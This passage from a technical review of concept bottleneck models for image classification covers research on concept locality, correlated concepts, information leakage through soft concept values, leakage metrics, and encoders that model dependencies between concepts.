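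Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this systematically. They call a concept predictor local if it depends only on the part of the image that shows the concept, and they measured locality in three ways:

- They searched for the change outside the relevant region that altered the prediction most.
- They compared images with the same true value for a concept and recorded the largest difference between the predictions.
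- They blacked out either the relevant region or an unrelated one and compared the effects.

The first experiments used artificial images of up to eight objects, each independently a triangle or a square. Every network predicted all the concepts perfectly. Yet the worst-case change to irrelevant parts of the image moved predictions by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. As in the dSprites experiment, the networks violated separation even though the shapes were uncorrelated in the data.

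However, a worst-case change may not resemble any input the model will encounter. When Raman and colleagues blacked out the relevant object, a seven-layer network's prediction changed by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.05 for an unrelated object. The network therefore relied mostly on the relevant object, even though an adversary could fool it.

In the bird model, blacking out the relevant part of the bird moved the prediction by 0.113, barely more than the 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, the model could still predict the tail's colour after the tail had been blacked out. The difference was larger for everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, at 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

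Raman and colleagues suggest that newer designs might help, including the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. On the artificial images, the CEM reduced the worst-case change from 1.00 to 0.72. But masking an unrelated object changed its predictions almost as much as masking the relevant one (0.355 against 0.380), so the CEM was much worse than the ordinary model at distinguishing between objects.

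### Whether better training data are enough

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues suspected that the bird data had caused the results of their 2023 saliency study. For *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), they therefore made images of three playing cards, in which each card is a concept and the label is the type of poker hand. Every annotated card was visible. When the card combinations varied, most concepts had 70–80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. In a network trained without concept annotations, the share was only 30–40%, about what an even spread across the three cards would give.

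Furby and colleagues then made a version with one fixed set of three cards for each type of hand. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the encoder could not learn from the training data which was which. For most concepts, little of the relevance was now on the correct card, but concept accuracy was slightly higher than with random cards (99.99% compared with 99.93%).

The results for real chest x-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues compared the relevance maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. On average, no more than about 40% of a concept's relevance fell inside the outline. Per-image annotations did better than class-level ones for some findings and worse for others. But with class-level annotations, the maps for different concepts all highlighted similar areas, so a concept could score well just because its outline happened to overlap those areas. Accurate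 annotations and varied combinations of concepts were enough for playing cards, but the x-ray experiment doesn't establish that they would be enough in a hospital.

### When two concepts occur together

Heidemann and colleagues measured how strong a correlation between concepts must be to cause problems. For each dataset, they generated 10,000 images containing two to four 3D shapes each and made a chosen pair of shapes appear together more often than chance. They then tested the encoders on images without that correlation.

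In one series, the pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets). Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together, the encoder identified the torus 99.5% of the time and the icosphere 43.1%, because it had learned the easier shape and used it for both concepts. With other pairs, accuracy fell on both shapes, for example to 66% on cubes and 78% on spheres.

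The correlation also reduced accuracy on shapes outside the pair. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy fell to 45% on cubes and to 81% on cylinders, even though cylinders were correlated with neither. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders share visual features, and that the encoder doesn't learn these features properly if it can use cones to predict cubes.

A test set with the same correlations as the training data didn't reveal the problem. If no uncorrelated images are available, one can compare accuracy when both concepts are present or both absent with accuracy when only one is present. On CUB, accuracy for strongly correlated concepts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, was lower when only one was present. This comparison can miss more complicated dependencies. In a dataset of German traffic signs, the model seemed by this measure to have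 learned the digit 1 well, but removing that digit barely changed the prediction for it. Removing the digit 2 changed the predictions for both digits.

Raman and colleagues give a theoretical reason why high accuracy is uninformative here. Suppose an encoder already recognises some concepts perfectly, and there are s different clues among them, such as "red throat present", that each occur with probability at least β and predict a further concept with error at most α. Their theorem states that an encoder can then predict the further concept, without detecting it in the image, with an error of at most

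$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With three clues that each occur half the time and are never wrong, the bound is 12.5%. Its second term is the chance that none of the clues occurs, assuming they are independent. If the three always occur together, they are all absent half the time, and the error can reach 25%. The bound therefore needs an independence condition of this kind, but strong correlations can still make a concept predictable without any direct evidence for it.

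Heidemann and colleagues tried two repairs. Training a separate network for each concept mostly contained the side effects, raising accuracy on cylinders by 18 points in the cube-and-cone example, but it didn't reliably help the correlated pair. Giving more weight to training images that showed only one of the pair did help. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. In a separate dataset that paired the cube with the cone, it raised accuracy on the cube from 75.6% to 83.2% at the same correlation. If each shape appears in half the images, a correlation of 0.94 leaves about 3% that show only one of the two. Reweighting can't be used at a correlation of 1, because no images show only one.

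### Swapping one attribute

Real photographs rarely include the unusual combinations needed for such tests, but researchers can now generate them. Skirzyński and colleagues' robot generator can change how often each combination of body parts occurs between training and testing. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce 38,400 realistic pictures of 33 CUB bird species, each with one substituted attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. They filtered the pictures with a vision-language model and human checks, then tested whether models trained on CUB detected the new attribute and stopped predicting the old one.

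| Model and training labels | Detects new attribute | Stops reporting old attribute | Accuracy on same attributes, CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate network per concept, class-level | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| Independent bottleneck, per-image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
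| Joint bottleneck, per-image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 83.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Guessing is a slightly unfair baseline, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a cautious model will usually answer "absent". It is more informative to compare how often the same model reported the new and old attributes. The independent bottleneck reported the new attribute in 41% of the pictures and the old one, which was no longer there, in 48%. The joint model showed the same pattern.

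Differences between generated pictures and photographs might explain some of the drop. But Bader and colleagues chose species for which a classifier trained on CUB recognised every unaltered generated picture, so the pictures weren't generally unrecognisable to networks. The swap separates the attribute from both the bird's other concepts and every other clue to its species, so the experiment can't show which of these the models relied on.

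Neither remedy from the earlier experiments worked here. Separate networks for each concept, which had limited the side effects on artificial shapes, almost never detected the new attribute. Per-image labels made the bottleneck models less likely to predict the old attribute, but also less likely to detect the new one. These labels come from single annotators and contain many errors, and they don't add unusual birds to the training set, so they meet neither of the conditions that had worked for playing cards. Large vision-language models such as CLIP had the same difficulty. When choosing among an attribute's possible values, the best model picked the new one 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

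In the 2026 audit, when each concept score came from a small patch of the photograph instead of the whole image, a classifier's accuracy in recovering the species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. This is close to the 37.5% that classifiers achieved from the per-image annotations, so most of the extra information about species had come from outside the patches. Raman and colleagues had found that a network's depth mattered more than how much of the image it could use, but they measured worst-case changes in artificial images, where the other objects held no useful clues.

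However, small patches didn't ensure that the encoder used the right part of the bird. With class-level labels, it used patches of the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. A head can be enough to identify a species, and the species determines the class-level label for the tail.

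## Leakage of extra information into the learned concepts

An encoder can classify every concept correctly and still pass on information that the concepts don't contain. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of cats and dogs whose only concepts are fur and a tail. If every animal in the data has both, an encoder might give "fur" a probability of 0.99 and "tail" 0.98 for each cat, and the reverse for each dog. All of these values round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor that receives the probabilities can classify every animal correctly by comparing them.

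Joint training rewards this leakage. If cats and dogs are equally common and the encoder always outputs 0.99 for both concepts, the label predictor can do no better than chance, and the label loss is 1 bit per photograph. Lowering one value to 0.98 adds about 0.015 bits to the concept loss and removes the 1 bit of label loss, so the total loss falls for any λ below about 68. A smaller gap adds even less concept loss, so in principle no finite λ removes the incentive, although a smaller gap is also harder for the label predictor to use.

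The explanation "has fur and a tail" no longer gives the reason for the prediction, because it is true of both cats and dogs. Interventions also work less well. A person who confirms that the animal has fur and a tail sets both values to 1, which erases the difference between them and leaves the model no basis for choosing between cat and dog.

### Leakage without joint training

Soft concepts can leak extra information even when the encoder is trained separately and has no incentive to leak it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using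 the encoder's concept probabilities. The true concept values can't distinguish odd from even digits in this data, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

The extra information comes from how the data are distributed. A classifier's probability depends on how far an image lies from its decision boundary, so it varies even among images that get the same answer. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" value had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone can distinguish odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

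*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates leakage with a simple example of four clusters of points in a plane, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point lies above or below a roughly horizontal line through the middle. The labels alternate from bottom to top, so predicting them requires knowing the height as well as the side. A soft concept preserves the height. Label accuracy was 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard ones.

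A perfectly calibrated encoder would have leaked nothing in the digit experiment, because the correct probability of a 4 was zero for every image, but calibration doesn't prevent leakage in general. Suppose half of a clinic's patients can't stand, and the clinic x-rays them with a portable machine whose blurred images never show whether there is a spur. Half the patients in each group have a spur. The correct probability of a spur is then 0 or 1 for a sharp x-ray and 0.5 for a blurred one. If the clinic refers exactly the patients who can't stand, a value of 0.5 identifies every referral, although spurs are unrelated to referral. The soft concept therefore carries one bit about the label that the annotated concept lacks, even though every probability is correct.

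Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty about a concept should count as leakage. Lockhart and colleagues treat it as legitimate information. They tested a method that preserves it by averaging the hard predictions of many random variants of the encoder. This raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2% on a dataset where the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two labels, but accuracy on the four clusters stayed near 50%. Under definitions based on what the annotated concept contains, this uncertainty still counts as leakage.

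Leakage gets worse when concepts are missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities. Each concept indicated whether one quantity was positive, and the label indicated whether at least two were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The best possible AUC for predicting the label from the true values of two concepts is 0.875. A joint model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its learned concepts also predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

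Two apparent remedies were unreliable. An extra, unlabelled value in the bottleneck did not consistently pick up the missing concept. Concept whitening makes the learned concepts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on one another, and Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the values meant for the others. Leakage also made one concept look more important to the label predictor than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

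### What corrections do to soft models

Havasi and colleagues measured the effects on the CUB bird dataset and the hospital records. Their concept accuracy metric counts an example as correct only if the model predicts every concept correctly.

| Model | Birds: all concepts correct | Birds: species correct | Hospital: all concepts correct | Hospital: warning score correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
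| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint bird model named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. A model that got each concept right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would have the same concept score, so the low score doesn't mean the encoder barely recognised the concepts. Havasi and colleagues argue that a model with such a low concept score could predict species so well only through leakage. These results alone don't prove this, because a list of predicted concepts with a few errors can still be closer to the right species' list than to any other.

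Interventions provide stronger evidence. Havasi and colleagues replaced the learned values with the true ones, one group of concepts at a time. The hard model and the independently trained soft model improved, but the sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse and still made mistakes after every concept was correct. The true values are enough to predict the label, since Parisini and colleagues found that even a linear label predictor trained on them is almost perfect on CUB. The sequential and joint models' label predictors had learned to use the particular values that their encoders produced. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause, which is that these label predictors were rarely trained on values of exactly 0 or 1.

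Both concept sets are complete, so the learned concepts as a group can't contain information about the label that the annotated concepts lack. But a single learned concept can contain information that its annotated counterpart lacks. For example, a learned "wing colour" value might reveal the species, which wing colour alone does not, even though the full list of concepts does. Leakage can therefore mean extra information in the whole set or in a single concept, and the available measures differ in which of these they detect.

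### Measuring leakage beyond the full concept list

The measure that Makonnen and colleagues use conditions on the full list of annotated concepts:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C)$$

For the cats and dogs, this is one bit. They estimate it as in the completeness check, by comparing the log losses of two predictors, but with the learned concepts in place of the image.

The researchers tested the estimate on synthetic data in which some input features affect the concepts and others leak into the learned values. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the estimates fell in nearly every setting. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most consistent results. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, which shows how noisy the method can be. Because the true amount of leakage was unknown,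 the experiment confirms only that the estimates tend to move in the right direction.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the same definition but locate the leakage in particular groups of examples. They fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the true, hard concepts. Then they check whether each final group could be split further using the soft values of the concepts that formed it, with the same minimum group size. Any information gained from such a split must come from the soft values.

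The earlier encoder outputs 0.9 for a spur, 0.2 for a screw alone and 0.1 for neither, and the clinic refers patients with either feature. The first tree separates patients with a spur from those without. The clinic refers everyone in the first group, so no further split helps. In the second group, a split between 0.1 and 0.2 identifies every referral, a gain of 0.469 bits. The average gain over the two equal groups is 0.23 bits, the same as I(Y;Ĉ|C), but the tree also shows that all of it comes from patients without a spur.

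### Measuring leakage concept by concept

Parisini and colleagues compare each learned concept with its own annotated version. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that a learned concept carries about the label, as a share of the label's entropy:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\frac{\big[I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)\big]_+}{H(Y)}$$

where the subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero.

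Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. It first scales the information that two variables share by their entropies:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

It then subtracts the annotated pair's value from the learned pair's:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\big[J(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)-J(C_i,C_j)\big]_+$$

Each model gets two overall scores, one averaged over concepts and the other over pairs. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both its scores are higher, or if one is higher and the other is about the same.

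They compared their scores with two that Espinosa Zarlenga and co-authors had introduced in 2023. The oracle impurity score (OIS) uses small networks to predict each annotated concept j from each learned concept i, and then from the annotated concept i. If π holds the AUCs of these predictions and k is the number of concepts, the score is

$$\text{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\left\lVert \pi(\hat C,C)-\pi(C,C)\right\rVert_F$$

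where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. The niche impurity score (NIS) tests whether a group of learned concepts can predict a concept outside the group, so it can detect information that several concepts hold jointly. Neither score involves the label, so a model could pass on information about the label alone without affecting them.

### Equal accuracy, different leakage

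To show that accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy that responded very differently to interventions. Their intervention loss is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the model's accuracy after someone corrects all its concepts. "Logit" models pass on unbounded scores instead of probabilities.

| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention loss (points) |
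|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

Both soft models of 3D shapes were perfect on the test set, but one of them was wrong about two-thirds of the time when given the correct concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in every pair, while OIS varied too much between runs to separate them.

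Parisini and colleagues then trained models at many values of λ on eight datasets, including CUB and photographs of skin lesions, and correlated each score with the intervention loss. For CTL the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight. For ICL it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, and for OIS from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL outperformed OIS on every dataset. The correlation for ICL was slightly lower than for OIS on three of the eight, although the paper reports that both of its scores outperform OIS on all of them. On skin lesions, where the correlation for CTL was 0.49, CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in intervention loss.

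The intervention loss is also a limited measure because it assumes that someone corrects every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that people are more likely to correct a few concepts, which can do harm even when correcting all of them would not.

CTL and ICL may overlap in practice. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained a joint model to sort illustrated news articles into categories. Concepts with higher CTL also tended to have higher ICL, and concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more about the label. The "true" concept values in that study came from similarity scores computed by other networks, so some of the apparent leakage could reflect errors in those values.

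### Causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to test four possible causes.

The first is weak supervision of the concepts. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. When λ was about 10 or higher, some models stopped learning the task properly, and in others leakage rose again. Finding the best value of λ therefore requires measuring leakage at several settings.

The second source of leakage is a representation with more capacity than the concept needs. Logit models leaked more than soft ones even at their best λ. CEMs have far more capacity, since they compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A CEM mixes the two according to the concept's probability and passes the mixture to the label predictor. Training compares only the probability with the annotation, so the vectors can also encode almost any other information that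 helps predict the label. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left a CEM's label accuracy essentially unchanged. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* likewise found that one can't reconstruct a CEM's predictions from the concept probabilities it displays.

Stronger supervision doesn't solve this, since raising λ gave each CEM vector more information about the other concepts as well as its own. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs can also show good results after interventions despite severe leakage. During training, a CEM receives random corrections, each of which selects the vector that matches the concept's true state. The model can learn to put more label information in that vector than in the other one, so that corrections raise accuracy regardless of what the concept means. They call this alignment leakage and found it on CUB and one synthetic dataset,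 but not on the other three datasets they tried.

The third cause of leakage is an incomplete concept set. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover, so training might encode any evidence of spread in a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly remove that evidence. In their experiments, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

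The fourth cause is a label predictor that is too simple. A linear predictor can't represent a rule such as referring patients who have a spur or a narrowed joint but not both. A jointly trained model can get around this limit if the encoder shifts its "spur" value according to whether the joint is narrowed. Leakage was higher with an unsuitable linear predictor in 7 of 9 comparisons. This is a problem because people often choose linear predictors for interpretability.

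The last two causes have similar symptoms, but one can tell them apart before building the model. If a flexible predictor trained on the true concepts is much more accurate than a linear one, the linear predictor is the problem. If no predictor trained on them does well, the concepts are probably insufficient.

### Testing the measures

Small constructed examples show where the measures disagree. In each row below, the conditional measure is in bits, and CTL and ICL are averages over the concepts.

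| Example | I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral for a spur or a screw; a hard "spur" value detects either | 0.23 | 0.24 | – |
| Referral for a spur or a screw; a hard "spur" value detects screws | 0.23 | 0 | – |
| Referral for a spur or a narrowed joint, not both; the soft "spur" value also reveals the referral | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two soft concepts reveal the label only in combination | 1 | 0 | 0 |
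| The label predictor uses the image and ignores accurate concepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, spurs and screws agree in 90% of patients, as before. The encoder that detects screws has lost information about spurs and gained the same amount about screws. It predicts referrals exactly as well as the true concept does, so CTL is zero. The conditional measure detects the difference because, among patients without a spur, the learned value identifies those with a screw. With a single concept, CTL multiplied by H(Y) cannot exceed I(Y;Ĉ|C), so it can understate leakage but not exaggerate it.

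This encoder also shows that hard concepts can leak, because it passes on only 0 or 1. An encoder trained only on spur annotations may well learn to detect screws if they are easier to see. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random boundaries between images, captured more information about handwritten digits than one might expect. Parisini and colleagues, however, treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, and Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage entirely to soft values.

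If hard models can leak, a leakage score above zero for them isn't necessarily wrong. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless criticise the older scores, OIS and NIS, for being well above zero for hard models, and favour CTL and ICL for being close to zero. A better reason to doubt OIS is that it squares the differences, so the score also rises when a learned concept is less informative about the other concepts than its annotated version is. Ordinary mistakes can therefore look like leakage.

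In the third row, the two concepts are independent, each is present in half the patients, and together they determine the referral. The conditional measure is zero, as it must be for any complete concept set, but intervening on "spur" would still remove information that the label predictor relies on. The soft models of Havasi and colleagues could fail this way after corrections, even with complete concept sets. CTL and ICL can detect the problem.

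The fourth row uses an exclusive-or. An example is a set of drawings of cats and dogs in which fur and tails occur independently of each other and of the species. The encoder gives each present concept 0.98 or 0.99 and each absent one 0.01 or 0.02. For "fur", it uses the higher value if the drawing has a dark background, as half of them do regardless of species, fur or tail. For "tail", it makes the same choice for cats and the opposite choice for dogs. Each value alone is unrelated to the species and to the other value, so CTL and ICL are both zero, but comparing the two values always identifies the species. OIS and NIS wouldn't detect this either, because the extra information concerns neither concept. A classifier given all the values at once could find it, provided it can learn an exclusive-or. Training may seldom produce a code this elaborate when simpler ones are available, but a zero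 on the one-at-a-time scores doesn't rule it out.

The conditional measure also depends on which annotations one treats as true. If C is CUB's class-level lists, the measure is zero for any encoder, even one that recognises the species from the sea behind the bird and outputs that species' typical concepts. The same encoder would appear to leak a lot if C were the per-image annotations, which identify the species much less reliably.

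### Models that bypass their concepts

A real model resembles the last row of the table. Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model on their robot images, using the concepts that annotators might list. The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) had by far the lowest scores, 0.0017 for CTL and zero for ICL, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for the standard bottleneck. These figures come from a single training run, but the difference has a structural cause. Until someone intervenes, an ECBM predicts the label from its encoding of the image instead of from the concepts, so training does little to push extra label information into them. By these measures, the model that uses its concepts least also has the least leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this result by counting any such bypass of the concepts as leakage.

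Skirzyński and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't depend on estimating information. They intervened on each model by rounding its probability for each selected concept to yes or no and supplying the result as if it were a correction. The yes-or-no answers stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from discarding whatever else the model was using.

With CLIP-labelled concepts, the standard bottleneck lost 11.3 percentage points on the affected robots, compared with 14.7 when it received the true values. With concepts from a language model, it lost 7.8 points in both cases. So most or all of the harm came from removing the soft values, and the content of the corrections made little difference. The ECBM lost 6.0 points on the concepts for which its leakage scores were near zero, and 44.5 points on the CLIP-labelled concepts.

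Rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as the 0.5 for a blurred x-ray, so the test can't distinguish that uncertainty from a hidden code. The test misses the hard screw detector too, because rounding doesn't change a value that is already 0 or 1.

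## The assumption that concepts are independent of one another given the input

A concept encoder usually outputs one probability per concept. A hard model needs the probability of every complete combination of concept values, because its prediction is a sum over those combinations. The usual way to get it is to multiply:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(c_i\mid x)$$

This factorised form is correct only if the concepts are independent of one another given the image. This assumption can hold without screening off, which requires the concepts to suffice for the label, and screening off can hold without it. In the clinic that refers patients for a spur or a screw, the only concept is the spur, so the product is trivially correct, but the concept set is incomplete. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) relies on both assumptions, since it states screening off formally and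 multiplies the separate probabilities in its prediction formula.

Concepts can also be correlated in the population and still satisfy the assumption. Bone spurs and narrowed joints both become more common with age, but a sharp x-ray shows whether each is present. All the probability then falls on one combination of concepts, so the product of the individual probabilities equals the joint probability exactly. The assumption can fail only when the image leaves at least two concepts uncertain.

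### An ambiguous photograph

Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, each with probability 0.5, but never both (Havasi and colleagues use these two concepts as an example of mutual exclusion). The encoder correctly gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities as if the concepts were independent then assigns 0.25 each to fur alone, scales alone, both, and neither.

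Half the probability is assigned to combinations that never occur, so the label predictor had no examples of them to learn from. If it happens to predict "mammal" for both, summing over the combinations gives mammals a probability of 75% instead of 50%. A soft model can avoid this error because its label predictor receives the two values of 0.5 directly and can learn what that pair implies.

The problem grows with the number of concepts. If a photograph could show either of two bird species whose concept lists differ in ten places, the product spreads the probability evenly over 1,024 lists. Only two of those lists describe a real species, and together they receive about 0.2% of the probability.

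The assumption also makes corrections less effective. It implies that p(c_j | x, c_i) = p(c_j | x), so learning the value of one concept never changes the probability of another. If a person confirms that the animal has fur, the probability of scales stays at one half, when it should fall to zero. For the two birds, one correction should determine all ten concepts, but a factorised model needs ten.

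### Predicting the concepts in order

Havasi and colleagues replaced the product with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts before it:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so it can represent any distribution over the concepts. For the blurred photograph, the encoder gives fur a probability of 0.5. It then gives scales a probability of 0 if it has drawn "fur" and 1 if it has drawn "no fur". To predict a label, the model draws 200 complete lists of concept values in this way and averages the label predictor's outputs.

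Corrections need an extra step, because a corrected concept may come late in the order, after the model has already drawn the concepts it should affect. Havasi and colleagues use importance sampling:

1. Go through the concepts in order, drawing each one as usual but setting the corrected ones to the values the person supplied.
2. Weight each list by the probability that the encoder would have given to the supplied values.
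3. Take the weighted average of the label predictions.

If a person confirms scales, half the lists still contain fur. But the encoder gives scales a probability of zero after fur, so the lists with fur get zero weight. The correction therefore lowers the probability of fur, an earlier concept, to zero.

On the CUB birds, the autoregressive model got every concept right in 81.4% of photographs, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary hard model, and its label accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 79.5%. On the hospital records, it got every concept right in 41.0% of cases, compared with 38.7%, and its label accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 46.6%. Both concept sets are complete, so the gains come from a better encoder and not from extra concepts. The autoregressive model also responded best to corrections on both datasets.

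The bird result needs some caution because each species has a single list of concepts. An encoder that has identified a few of them can infer the rest without detecting them. It might even do worse on birds with one swapped attribute, because typical combinations are misleading there.

The method is also slow. On the hospital records, a pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

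### Modelling dependence with a covariance

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, sought the same benefit at lower cost. Their encoder predicts a normal distribution over the concepts' logits η, with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair:

$$\eta\mid x\sim\mathcal N(\mu(x),\Sigma(x))$$

The concepts are independent given the logits, but correlated logits make the concepts dependent given the image. When a person corrects a set of concepts S, the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution gives the new means of the others, R:

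$$\bar\mu_R=\mu_R+\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta'_S-\mu_S)$$

Here η′ holds the logits that represent the correction. Suppose "yellow primary colour" and "yellow crown" both have a mean logit of −1, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Moving the first logit to 2 raises the mean of the second by 0.8 × 3, to 1.4. The probability of a yellow crown, computed at the mean logit, rises from 27% to 80%.

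Koh and colleagues set η′ for a present concept to the 95th percentile, but if the original logit was already higher, the correction would push related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search within a 99% confidence region for the value of η′ that best fits the correction, and only allow moves in the right direction.

Before any corrections, the model's accuracy was similar to that of the other models. On the bird data, its label accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a hard bottleneck and 69.2% for an autoregressive one. With a few corrections, its accuracy rose faster than theirs. The autoregressive model matched or overtook it only when people had corrected nearly all the concepts, and took 15 times as long to make predictions.

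A covariance describes only pairs of concepts. In the earlier example of two coins and a record of whether they differ, every pair is independent, so this model would treat all three as independent. An autoregressive encoder could represent how the record depends on both coins together.

Several other designs pass information between concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains a separate network to update all the concepts after one is corrected. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns a graph of related concepts and passes information along its edges before predicting the label. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the covariance to unnamed variables, so a correction can change those too.

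### Scoring whole combinations

The energy-based model from Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, scores complete combinations of image, concepts and label. It adds three energies, where a lower value means a better match:

$$E(x,c,y)=E_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c)+\lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y)$$

The first two terms compare the image with the label and with each concept separately. The third compares the whole concept list with the label, so it can penalise impossible combinations. The model predicts by searching for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. It holds any corrected concept fixed, so confirming a yellow breast can also make a yellow belly more probable.

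On CUB, this model got every concept right for 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for the CEM, the best alternative tested. Average accuracy on individual concepts hardly differed, at 97.3% and 96.5%. On celebrity faces, where the annotations describe individual photographs, the model got every concept right for 47.8% of photographs, compared with 47.3% for the best alternative. The difference between the two datasets suggests that much of the gain on birds comes from matching the list of concepts to a species.

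The energy-based model also predicted concepts best after corrections, but its label accuracy fell below that of the ordinary bottleneck and the CEM. Xu and colleagues attribute this to those models' strict bottlenecks, which give a few correct concepts a larger effect on the label.

### Causal graphs over the concepts

Correlations between concepts may not last. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) object that covariance models capture only associations, including spurious ones. They arrange the concepts in a causal graph and predict each concept from its direct causes. An algorithm finds candidate links in the data, and a language model with access to reference documents sets the direction of each link or removes it.

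On a simulated medical dataset with eight true links, the data alone gave a graph with three errors, and the language model reduced these to one. On a weather dataset with 66 links, the model corrected none of the 22 errors.

In one test, all the odd digits in the training images were green, and the test images reversed the pattern. Every model initially failed to predict whether the test digits were odd. Once someone supplied the correct digit, the causal model improved the most, to about 90% accuracy, because the language model had removed the link from colour to parity.

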